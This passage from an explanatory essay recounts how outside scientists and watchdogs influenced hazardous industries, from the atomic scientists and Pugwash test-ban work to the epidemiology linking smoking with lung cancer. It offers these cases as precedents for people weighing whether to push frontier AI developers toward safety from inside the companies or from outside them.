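# Outside scientists and watchdogs as precedents for shaping hazardous industries

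## What outside watchdogs do and what makes them effective

An outside watchdog is a person or group that scrutinises a hazardous industry without working for it, its regulator or a rival firm. Since 1945, watchdogs have included physicists who lobbied over atomic weapons, epidemiologists who studied smokers, biologists who went to court over pesticides and doctors who rechecked the trial data behind prescription drugs. Almost none of them had the power to give orders, so they needed a lever, which is a way to make a company or agency act, such as evidence, a hearing, a lawsuit or publicity. They usually also needed a forum, which is a place where somebody has to hear or answer a critic's evidence, such as a court, a licensing hearing or a legislature.

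Much of what they did is called public interest science, which is technical work for citizens and the public debate rather than for a government or corporate client. The American physicists Perl, Primack and von Hippel, in *Public-interest science* (1974), used the term for scientists leaving industrial and governmental channels and helping to take an issue to the public or the courts. In their account, this work is mostly opposition, and it comes late, after internal objections or government regulation have failed. They did not think opposition was enough. Critics of heavy pesticide use also promoted other ways to control pests, and scientists uneasy about the pace of nuclear power argued for energy conservation and alternative energy sources.

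How well outside watchdogs have worked matters in practice to people who worry about artificial intelligence. They can join a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and try to make the technology safer from within, or they can stay out and put pressure on the developers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes building AI as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A frontier AI company should shut down*, answers that the companies' safety research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that one of them could instead spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob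 Coxon said he was leaving the company rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the same week that AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose a restraint that the leaders could not safely manage alone. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the work of researchers who look to the early years of the atomic bomb for guidance.

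### Advisers, whistleblowers and paid friends

Official advisers are the people most easily confused with outside watchdogs, partly because the same scientist can be both in one career. Perl and colleagues counted about 1,500 committees of scientists advising the executive branch of the US government in the early 1970s. Advisers see inside information and talk to the people who decide, but they have to keep what they learn confidential. Primack and von Hippel (1974) described the resulting conflict in a chapter called *The Advisor's Dilemma* in *Advice and Dissent*, their book of case studies on technological controversies. An adviser who hears officials mislead the public and corrects them will probably lose access, and a more pliable person may then take the seat. Most advisers therefore keep quiet and save their influence for a later occasion, which may never come.

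A few government advisers have spoken publicly. In 1968, a presidential panel chaired by Kenneth Pitzer examined the safety of large underground nuclear tests and found a significant danger that blasts in the Aleutian Islands would set off earthquakes and tidal waves. The government kept the report secret, but the President's science adviser gave Pitzer permission to give his personal views, and he helped make the concern public (von Hippel and Primack, 1972, in *Science*).

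Primack and von Hippel concluded that public information and public activity had influenced the outcome of every controversy they studied far more than confidential advice had. Their choice of cases favours this conclusion, because they picked issues that had erupted into national debates. When an adviser quietly talked an agency out of a bad idea, there was no debate for them to study.

A whistleblower works inside the organisation and speaks out against it. Ernest Fitzgerald, a Pentagon cost analyst, revealed the cost overruns on the C-5A transport aircraft and lost his job in 1969. According to *Advice and Dissent*, he got it back, with three years' pay, only because memos that surfaced during the Watergate investigation let him prove why the Pentagon had abolished his post. Company scientists had even less protection. Du Pont warned its retired staff that it could cancel their pensions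 for "any activity harmful to the interest of the company".

Insiders know the most about an industry's hazards but are the least likely to speak about them. In 1966 a laboratory under government contract reported that the weedkiller 2,4,5-T caused birth defects. Officials sent the report back for "further study" for three and a half years, while the US military sprayed the chemical over South Vietnam. None of the industry or government scientists who knew of the finding spoke up. The finding came out as a by-product of an investigation by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. When a manufacturer then suggested that an impurity was to blame, researchers repeated the experiments in about six weeks.

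Industry-funded groups can look like watchdogs, with scientists on the letterhead and a public-spirited name, but they don't meet the definition because the party under scrutiny pays them. The distinction is not always clear. When the American Chemical Society prepared a handbook on pollution for legislators and the public, the President's science adviser encouraged the project but cautioned the chemists against bias in favour of the chemical industry. The handbook came out in 1969 and sold more than 50,000 copies.

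### Three kinds of control and their openings

Governments control hazardous technologies mainly in three ways, and an outsider's chances depend a good deal on which one applies.

Where the law requires a licence before operation, a company may not run a plant until an agency has examined that plant. This suits critics because the decision has a date, a place and often a hearing. The agency can admit outsiders to the proceeding as intervenors, with the right to present evidence. *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, the chapter in which Primack and von Hippel draw their general lessons, traces the national argument over reactor safety to licensing hearings for individual reactors. The argument then moved to hearings on emergency cooling systems in general, which the Atomic Energy Commission opened in January 1972. These were part of a rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency writes a general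 rule, usually with public comment and sometimes with hearings. US law also requires an environmental impact statement, a written assessment of effects and alternatives, before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. Opponents can challenge an inadequate statement in court.

Products such as drugs, food additives and pesticides need approval before sale. Outsiders have less room to influence these decisions, which usually depend on data from the manufacturer and advisers picked by the agency. They found another route in the case of the sweetener cyclamate. In October 1969 the law forced Robert Finch, the US health secretary, to ban cyclamates in food because they had caused cancer in animals. Over the Food and Drug Administration's protests, he let makers keep selling the same products without prescription as treatments for diabetes and obesity, and an advisory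 committee he later convened agreed with him. Then a Nader group published a report on the decision, and Congress investigated. The committee met again, with essentially no new evidence, and this time found no acceptable proof that cyclamates treated either condition. A total ban followed, though this doesn't settle whether cyclamates endanger people. Independent researchers can also attempt a reanalysis, a fresh analysis of data that a company or agency produced, if they can get the data.

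Under liability after harm, a company is free to sell its product but must pay if a court finds that it injured someone. Outsiders can't use this system until someone has been injured and sues. The lawsuit then gives them a broad opportunity, because discovery, the legal power of each party to obtain the other side's documents and testimony, can bring out papers that no regulator asked for.

### Five conditions for a hard fight

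Watchdogs win some fights easily, but even then they may have to keep watching until the work is done. In 1968 the Colorado Committee for Environmental Information, a local group of scientists, pointed out that the Army was storing nerve-gas bombs under the approach path to Denver's airport. Nobody had a great interest in keeping them there. The Army first proposed to send about twenty trainloads of chemical weapons across the country and dump them in the Atlantic, but after a public outcry it agreed to destroy the gas on site. The work bogged down once public attention drifted, and it got moving again in 1973 only after Denver's citizens renewed their pressure.

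*When Outsiders Can Be Effective* lists five things that success depends on in hard fights, which are over policies with billions of dollars behind them.

To be effective, outside watchdogs first need good timing. For years, biologists protested the spraying of herbicides over Vietnam without success. The American Association for the Advancement of Science paid for an expedition to document the damage only after Americans had turned against the war, and by then people were willing to look at the expedition's photographs.

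People must also see an obvious danger to themselves. The physicist William Shurcliff made the supersonic airliner a public concern by pointing out that each flight across the United States would expose a strip about fifty miles wide to a sonic boom.

Where the danger is too technical or remote for that, critics need an appropriate forum. DDT mostly worried birdwatchers and scientists. The Environmental Defense Fund, a small group of scientists and lawyers, sued over the use of DDT on Long Island and in western Michigan. The courts finally declined jurisdiction, but local officials who had seen the evidence stopped using it anyway. When courts did take up such cases, they asked whether the agency had weighed the hazard properly and, if it had not, told it to try again. They seldom ruled on the science itself. Still, a public finding that an agency had not done its job could embolden a hesitant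 state government to act for itself.

The fourth condition is local visibility. A few scientists with a good case can meet a mayor or a town council in person, which they can rarely do with a cabinet secretary. A local dispute can also become part of a national one, as when the Denver nerve gas gave people in the national debate over chemical and biological weapons something concrete to argue about. However, although the same chapter says to expect excellent local news coverage, it reports that the Colorado scientists at first found the national press easier to interest than their local papers.

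Finally, watchdogs need credibility, because an unknown critic of an official policy has to show that he is not a crank. In a dispute over plutonium pollution, the Colorado group shifted the burden of proof by publicly challenging the responsible agency to show the basis for its assurances. It attached a list of technical questions whose answers would let anyone check them. Even a flimsy organisation helps. *The Choice for Scientists and for Society*, the book's closing chapter, notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists took on the Atomic Energy Commission with little more than irregular meetings, a secretary and a post office box. Primack and von Hippel asked scientists to state the technical grounds for any political position they back with their authority, and to be as accurate in public as in their research. One reason for accuracy is to avoid false alarms, which are warnings of serious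 harm that later evidence does not support. Primack and von Hippel feared that the public might act rashly on a false alarm, and also that it might ignore the next warning.

Watchdogs' credibility is of little use if they object only in private. The US health department kept a blacklist of scientists for years, and twenty professional societies quietly petitioned it to stop, without result. In June 1969 Bryce Nelson, a reporter for *Science*, began publishing articles on the practice, and he obtained a list of forty-eight names, including a Nobel laureate's. More than a hundred newspaper and magazine articles followed within six months, and the department ended the practice in January 1970.

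Of the five conditions, critics have the most control over credibility, which they can largely build for themselves. They can also choose a promising locality. The Environmental Defense Fund, for example, tried to pick local cases that would set precedents elsewhere. Public mood, the nature of the hazard and the existence of a forum are mostly outside their control.

### Four questions, and why the last is the hardest

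Comparing cases as different as cigarettes and reactors takes a common set of questions:

- What did the outsiders know, and how did they know it?
- Which forum did they have?
- What changed?
- What would have happened without them?

Documents can usually settle the first three. The fourth concerns counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the outside watchdog, and nobody can observe the latter. For example, the herbicide expedition helped to end the spraying, according to most of its admirers' accounts. But the Association's leaders had hesitated for more than three years, during which the Army did the bulk of its defoliation, and the war was already unpopular when the expedition's members came home. Their counterfactual influence may have been to end an already reduced programme somewhat sooner.

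Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) write in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that a convincing historical case must show that challengers changed political leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of key representatives, or the speed or manner in which officials carried out a law. This standard is demanding but usable, and showing only that a ban followed a campaign does not meet it.

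Campaigners' own accounts are a poor guide to what worked. Teles and Schmitt observe in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2011) that many groups will claim to have been the decisive force behind the same law. They compare two American campaigns with similar strategies and very large resources, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. Health reform passed in 2010 while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor, and they allow that the difference may have been mainly luck. Hindsight also makes it harder to judge why a campaign succeeded, because people who know the outcome tend to believe they would have predicted it. Harris (2019), in *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, cites a review of 122 studies that found this bias to be real but modest. He also notes that a century of work on the causes of the First World War has produced no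 stable agreement. He advises putting little weight on any single case and more on patterns that recur across several.

The recurring patterns are less reliable because the sample leans towards successful movements. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from leading sociology journals, covering 54 movements or movement organisations. Thirty-one of the 54 came from five of the six American movement families that the *New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century. Analyses of the three most-covered movements (labour, black civil rights and feminism) found weak influence or none in 3 of 24 cases (12.5%), compared with 13 of 30 (43%) for all the others, including one case of negative influence. These movements set out to mobilise ordinary citizens. A committee of half a dozen scientists is much smaller, and its usual record could well be worse.

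The five conditions have the same weakness. Von Hippel and Primack admitted in 1972 that they could "equally easily" have listed cases in which scientists' protests had little effect, but they did not list them. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether the unsuccessful scientists lacked a timely issue, a forum or a good reputation, or had all three and failed anyway.

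## Atomic scientists after Hiroshima: the Federation of American Scientists and Pugwash, 1945 to 1963

The first scientists to campaign against nuclear weapons had worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of them tried to influence the bomb's use while they still worked there. On 17 July 1945, three weeks before the United States destroyed Hiroshima, the physicist Leo Szilard and 68 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*).

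According to Bridger (2011) in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, the politically active scientists wanted a demonstration of the bomb in an uninhabited place, shared information with the Allies, and international civilian control of nuclear energy after the war. They got only civilian control, which was limited to the United States.

### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

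In October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which gave a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. The Army had helped draft it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified in its favour. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the project's most famous physicists, thought the bill acceptable. Many of the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, disagreed. They objected to military control over research and wanted to share scientific information freely again now that the war was over.

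The scientists wrote to Congress, visited its members and talked to reporters. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported at the time that a House committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun to overhaul the bill. In November the local groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists in 1946. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put a civilian commission in charge. Groves fought this too, because he thought its security provisions were weak and wanted the military to keep custody of the weapons. Congress passed McMahon's bill the following summer, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act.

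The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* calls the group "instrumental" in the law's passage. Campaign groups can be expected to credit themselves, but the evidence here is better than in most cases. The argument that the first bill gave the military too much power defeated it, and *The President and the Bomb* attributes that argument particularly to the scientists' movement. TIME reported the committee's retreat as it happened. Amenta and colleagues accept a change in a bill's content as proof of influence. However, several legislators also opposed the first bill, and Congress would have passed some law on atomic energy without the scientists. The difference they made was probably to who ran the commission.

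They did much worse on openness. The Act banned the transfer of nuclear technology to other countries and required an FBI investigation of every scientist who wanted access to controlled information, according to Wikipedia's *United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

The scientists who had failed in July succeeded by December because they now had a public forum and Congress needed their help. Their July petition was secret, so officials could ignore it. By October the whole world knew about the bomb, the press was treating physicists as men of almost unlimited ability, and Congress had to legislate on a subject that few of its members understood. The scientists' request was also easier to grant, since changing who managed atomic energy at home was a much smaller concession than giving up a weapon in wartime.

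The scientists had no such forum for international control, since they could lobby American senators but had no way to lobby Stalin. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities, and the Americans would give up their bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the talks failed. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the Federation of American Scientists called for a new attempt at international control, but the US government decided to build the hydrogen bomb instead, according to a short history in the Federation's newsletter (1962).

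### Fallout and the demand for a test ban

Until 1954 the scientists mostly warned about a future war. Then hydrogen bomb tests created a danger in peacetime. Early that year an American test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers had expected. Its fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) includes a declassified document in which military analysts estimated that such a bomb could contaminate about 5,000 square miles at levels hazardous to human life.

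The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body created by the 1946 Act, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised doubts about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that was getting into food. Outsiders could check its assurances because fallout landed on farms and fishing boats, where the government could not classify it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, began studying the tests in 1954. His calculations indicated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity the tests released, and newspapers covered his findings widely.

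In St Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents, collected children's baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. The body absorbs strontium much as it absorbs calcium, so the amount in a tooth reflects how much the child absorbed while the tooth was forming. The first results, in 1961, showed rising levels in children born in the early 1950s. According to Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, a history of the early Pugwash conferences, the committee stayed strictly neutral because its members had seen what happened to Linus Pauling. Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, sued and picketed the government and in 1957 began a petition against nuclear testing that 11,000 scientists around the world eventually signed. Members of Congress and the press smeared him as a communist sympathiser.

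The critics were broadly right about the hazard. A 2001 US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, though scientists still dispute the effects of low doses.

Public alarm reached the top of the government. In May 1954 President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he suggested that a halt to testing might help. He said this about ten weeks after Bravo, before the teeth survey or Pauling's petition existed, so the first pressure came from the explosion itself. The scientists kept attention on the issue for nine years and gave people reasons to disbelieve official reassurance.

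### How Pugwash worked

On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. The Russell-Einstein manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race, and its signatories asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Twenty-two did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a country house. Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs then met once or twice a year.

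Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how the conferences worked. A small committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Participants discussed disarmament in private, speaking as individuals and not for their countries. Afterwards they were supposed to pass useful ideas quietly to contacts in their governments. The British and American organisers therefore tried to include scientists with ties to the establishment, whose presence also made it harder for critics to dismiss the meetings as a communist front.

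Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this channel more than most. He attended the second conference, in Canada in 1958, while serving on the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower had set up after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. As soon as he returned, he told the committee and the President that a test ban would not endanger American security. In 1960 he went to the Pugwash conference in Moscow and reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with John F. Kennedy on a ban. He became Kennedy's science adviser a few months later.

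### The dispute over underground tests

The main technical obstacle to a test ban was detecting cheating. An explosion in the air spreads debris that other countries can collect, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In April 1958 Eisenhower insisted that scientists from both sides agree on a monitoring system before any political talks. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had earlier rejected technical talks as a delaying tactic, according to the magazine Physics Today, but this time he agreed.

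The official experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. This encouraged the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to suspend testing and begin negotiations in the autumn.

The agreement among the experts soon broke down. An Air Force office studied a series of American underground tests from that autumn and concluded that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and that far more small earthquakes resembled low-yield tests. More doubtful tremors meant more inspections on Soviet soil. When the Americans presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet delegates called it a diversion. They were right to doubt the figures. Burr and Montford report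 that the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that its work was so secret that no one discovered the error for several years. Independent seismologists might well have caught it sooner if they had been able to see the data.

By the early 1960s the argument had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted about 20 and the Soviets offered about three. Pugwash made its most concrete contribution at a conference in September 1962, where three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large network of sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes. They argued that with enough good data, an international commission would need to request very few inspections.

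Soviet officials took up the idea within weeks, but Western governments were less enthusiastic. In December a British minister told Parliament that such stations could help but could not remove the need for some inspections (Hansard, 1962). In early 1963 the United States lowered its demand to eight or ten inspections and then to seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would not go above three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

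The negotiators finally dropped the problem of how to verify a ban on underground tests. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so it needed no black boxes or inspectors. John McCone, who had argued against stopping tests, had suggested much the same division in January 1959, when he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission.

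The treaty ended the fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, which was what the public had feared most. It did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

### How much of the treaty was theirs

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, has made the fullest case that scientists changed policy. In his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, he used Soviet archives to argue that the exchanges influenced Moscow as well as Washington. He found that the Soviet Foreign Ministry favoured more obediently pro-communist peace organisations over Pugwash, and that Khrushchev overruled the ministry after corresponding with Szilard.

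In another chapter of the volume by Kraft and Sachse, Fabian Lüscher traces a proposal by Szilard through the Soviet system. At the 1958 conference, Szilard suggested unofficial disarmament talks between ten or fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet delegation, took the proposal home, won the support of the head of the Soviet bomb programme and sent it to Khrushchev in June. The party leadership approved it on the 17th. No such meeting took place that year, but a revival of the idea in 1960 was more successful.

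This is good evidence that the channel worked, but weaker evidence that it influenced the treaty. The Soviet government had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s and stopped its tests in March 1958, so the Pugwash scientists did not have to persuade it to seek one. They could have changed its position on inspection, but they largely failed to do so.

On the American side, Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his Soviet contacts had been very important to his work for a ban. Rubinson found that Pugwash's influence in Washington was "intermittent and sporadic" under Eisenhower and peaked around 1963. In 1960 George Kistiakowsky, Wiesner's predecessor as science adviser, told the chairman of the American group that he doubted the conferences' value.

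Personal testimony of this kind supports much of the case for Pugwash. *History of philanthropy literature review pugwash*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the case fairly strong because people closely involved in the negotiations credited the conferences, but its author had not seen a detailed study of their impact. The archives have biases too. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista singles out a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group as particularly valuable, but the head wrote it to justify continued government support and so had an incentive to make the results sound impressive.

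State control of the Soviet delegates is another reason for doubt. The Communist Party approved each of them, and the delegation to the first meeting included Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially a translator, who monitored it for the KGB. For the second meeting, the delegates carried twelve pages of instructions to rally scientists against nuclear testing and present peaceful nuclear technology as harmless. An American who heard a Soviet colleague call for a test ban could not easily tell whether American arguments had persuaded him or he was following instructions. But delegates the party trusted could get an idea to Khrushchev, which independent dissidents could not have done.

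The leaders also had their own reasons to sign. Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. Khrushchev worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany and was quarrelling with the Chinese. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. These motives could have produced a treaty without Pugwash, but they explain less well why it covered the tests that caused fallout. The campaigners' influence is easier to see there. Burr and Montford credit years of anti-nuclear campaigning, along with the White House's own efforts, for the treaty's wide public support before the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

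### Levers that depended on access

In 1945 expertise was the scientists' best source of influence, because legislators had few other people to ask. That influence weakened once the experts disagreed in public. Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist who became the best-known opponent of a nuclear test ban, argued that the Soviets could muffle underground explosions, and officials who wanted to keep testing could cite him. Having built the bomb also gave the scientists a moral standing that won them a hearing, but it did not protect those whom opponents could portray as disloyal.

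Few other private groups had anything like Pugwash's trusted channel between rivals. The channel later helped to prepare the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but it depended on the goodwill of both governments. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some official advisers from pursuing bilateral talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

Most of these people had been insiders, and some still were. Wiesner was advising the President when he attended his first conference, so he does not count as an outside watchdog. Their access made these people useful, but it also made them careful. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, refused the American group's request for an official presidential greeting to that year's conference. Bernard Feld, one of the group's leaders, admitted in a letter that he took a more "establishment" attitude at the next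 meeting than he normally would have, because he felt that people in Washington were treating the conference as a test.

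## Smoking and lung cancer: independent epidemiology, 1950 to 1964

The atomic scientists' influence depended on access to governments, but the researchers who linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s did not need access to the tobacco industry. They could get smoking histories from patients and causes of death from official records.

Between 1922 and 1947, annual deaths attributed to lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 to 9,287. Some specialists thought hospitals were merely getting better at recognising the disease. Percy Stocks, a medical statistician, answered that the rise had been as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. Others blamed exhaust fumes and tarred roads. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) reports that Richard Doll, a young doctor who joined the search for a cause, at first thought these were more likely causes than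 cigarettes.

Smoking was hard to single out as a cause of lung cancer because about 80 per cent of British men smoked in 1950 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). The pathologist Ernest Kennaway had found a connection with cigarettes, but his work carried little weight because few people yet accepted statistical correlation as an explanation of disease, according to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the British debate. In February 1947 the Medical Research Council, a publicly funded body, held a conference on the problem. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill took on the investigation and hired Richard Doll. The Council neither sold nor regulated tobacco, so both men were outsiders to the industry.

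### The hospital studies of 1950

Doll and Hill chose a case-control study, in which researchers ask people with a disease (the cases) and similar people without it (the controls) about their past. If smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer, the two groups should have smoked about equally. The method is quick because nobody has to wait for healthy people to fall ill. German researchers had already used it. In a 1939 study, 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a review of the evidence, notes that English-language scientists seldom cited the German work until much later, partly because of the war.

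Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, used twenty London hospitals, which notified them of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel. Four almoners (hospital social workers) interviewed the patients. For each person with lung cancer, they also interviewed a patient without cancer of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. This produced 709 pairs, 649 of men and 60 of women. A smoker was anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. The men divided as follows:

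| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Men with other diseases | 622 | 27 |

Among the men with lung cancer, the odds of having smoked were 647 to 2, or 323.5. Among the controls, they were 622 to 27, or about 23. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 14. Because lung cancer is rare, this means smokers were roughly 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get it, provided the controls smoked about as much as the population they came from.

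The figure of 14 is imprecise because only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers. Had there been four, the ratio would have been 7, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 59. But chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a million times. Heavy smoking was also more common among the cancer patients when non-smokers were excluded. Among male smokers, 26 per cent of those with lung cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the controls.

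A more serious worry was that the interviewers nearly always knew who had which cancer, and might have questioned the lung cancer patients harder. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 of the patients they questioned had lung cancer. If the interviewers' expectations had inflated the answers, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too, but they had smoked about as much as the other patients without lung cancer.

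Doll and Hill reported one anomaly that they left unexplained. If smoke caused lung cancer, inhaling it should have increased the risk, but 61.6 per cent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 per cent of the smokers among the controls.

An American study had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. Ernst Wynder, a medical student in St Louis, became interested in lung cancer after attending the autopsy of a man who had smoked two packs a day. According to The ASCO Post's *Paving the Way for the Surgeon General's Report*, the chest surgeon Evarts Graham, a heavy smoker, doubted the connection but let Wynder use his case histories. They studied 605 men with the main types of lung cancer. Only 1.3 per cent had averaged less than a cigarette a day over the previous twenty years, compared with an estimated 14.6 per cent of other male hospital patients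 of the same ages. Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 13. Just over half of the cancer patients had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Graham gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

### Following smokers forward

Thun recounts that Doll was surprised by what he called the "great reluctance" of doctors and scientists to accept the findings. Some of their reluctance was reasonable. Case-control studies depend on what sick people remember, and on controls who may not be typical. They also don't directly measure death rates among smokers and non-smokers. A prospective study avoids the problem of sick people's recall by asking people about smoking while they are well, then recording who dies and of what. It is slow and expensive because, even among smokers, lung cancer kills few people in any one year.

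Doll and Hill began such a study in October 1951 by asking British doctors to fill in a short questionnaire. Burney (1959), writing as US Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, summarised the results for 40,701 doctors. Annual lung cancer deaths per 100,000 were 7 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. The heavy smokers' death rate was therefore about 24 times that of non-smokers, a ratio called the relative risk. Doctors who had given up smoking had a lower risk than those who continued, and the risk was lowest for those who had stopped at least ten years before.

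In early 1952 Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society, a private charity, started a larger study. They enrolled 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 and followed them for 44 months, during which 448 died of lung cancer. Smokers died of it at 10.7 times the rate of non-smokers. Both studies showed a very large difference, though the British ratios were less precise because only 3 of the first 120 doctors to die of lung cancer were non-smokers.

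The researchers' influence came from evidence that the tobacco companies did not own. It was drawn from patients, doctors and death certificates, so no company could withhold it in the way the US Air Force had withheld the seismic data behind its objections to a test ban. Anyone with access to a hospital could repeat the work. By the time the U.S. Public Health Service published *Smoking and Health* (1964), the report of an expert committee appointed by the Surgeon General, researchers had carried out 29 case-control studies of lung cancer. All but one, a study of women, found a higher proportion of cigarette smokers among the cancer patients than among the controls. Teams in different countries had chosen their controls in different ways, so a single hidden flaw was unlikely to explain all their results.

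### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's reply

Critics could still dispute what the numbers meant. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, found it suspicious that smokers also died more often of so many other diseases. Others pointed out that nobody had given laboratory animals lung cancer by making them breathe smoke. Cigarette tar caused skin cancer in mice, but that result might not apply to lungs.

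R. A. Fisher, one of the most eminent statisticians of the time, accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but doubted that smoking was the reason. In 1958 he proposed that certain genes might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to the disease. As evidence that genes affect smoking, he cited studies in which identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. He also emphasized the odd result about inhaling. Nobody could settle the matter by experiment, because that would have meant assigning people at random to smoke for decades. Doll and Hill had briefly considered a common cause in 1950 and dismissed it, saying they could not think of one.

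Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied in 1959 by working out how strong such a cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Then smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' is

(1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1)).

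If the gene is more common among smokers, this fraction is smaller than *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *r* is, and never larger than *r*. To produce a tenfold difference in lung cancer, the gene must therefore be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and raise the risk at least tenfold.

These conditions are hard to meet. If 5 per cent of non-smokers carried the gene, at least half of all smokers would have to carry it. If more than 10 per cent of non-smokers carried it, the gene could not explain the difference even if every smoker had it. These minimums understate what Fisher's explanation required, because a gene that only just met one of the two conditions would have to exceed the other by an infinite margin. If a gene multiplied the risk by 20 and every smoker carried it, it could produce the tenfold difference only if about 5 per cent of non-smokers carried it too.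 If half of smokers carried it, the share of non-smokers would have to be about 0.3 per cent.

Nobody knew of a gene, or anything else, that came close to accounting for the link between smoking and lung cancer. Such a gene would have to be more common in heavy smokers than in light ones, and less common in people who had quit. Even then it could not explain why lung cancer deaths had risen fifteenfold in 25 years, since a population's genes hardly change in that time.

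The argument left open the possibility of a hidden cause, but anyone who proposed one now had to show that it was strong enough to explain the association. The argument gives much less protection to weaker associations. Smokers died of coronary heart disease at about 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, and many differences between the two groups might be large enough to account for that.

### The Frank Statement and the research committee

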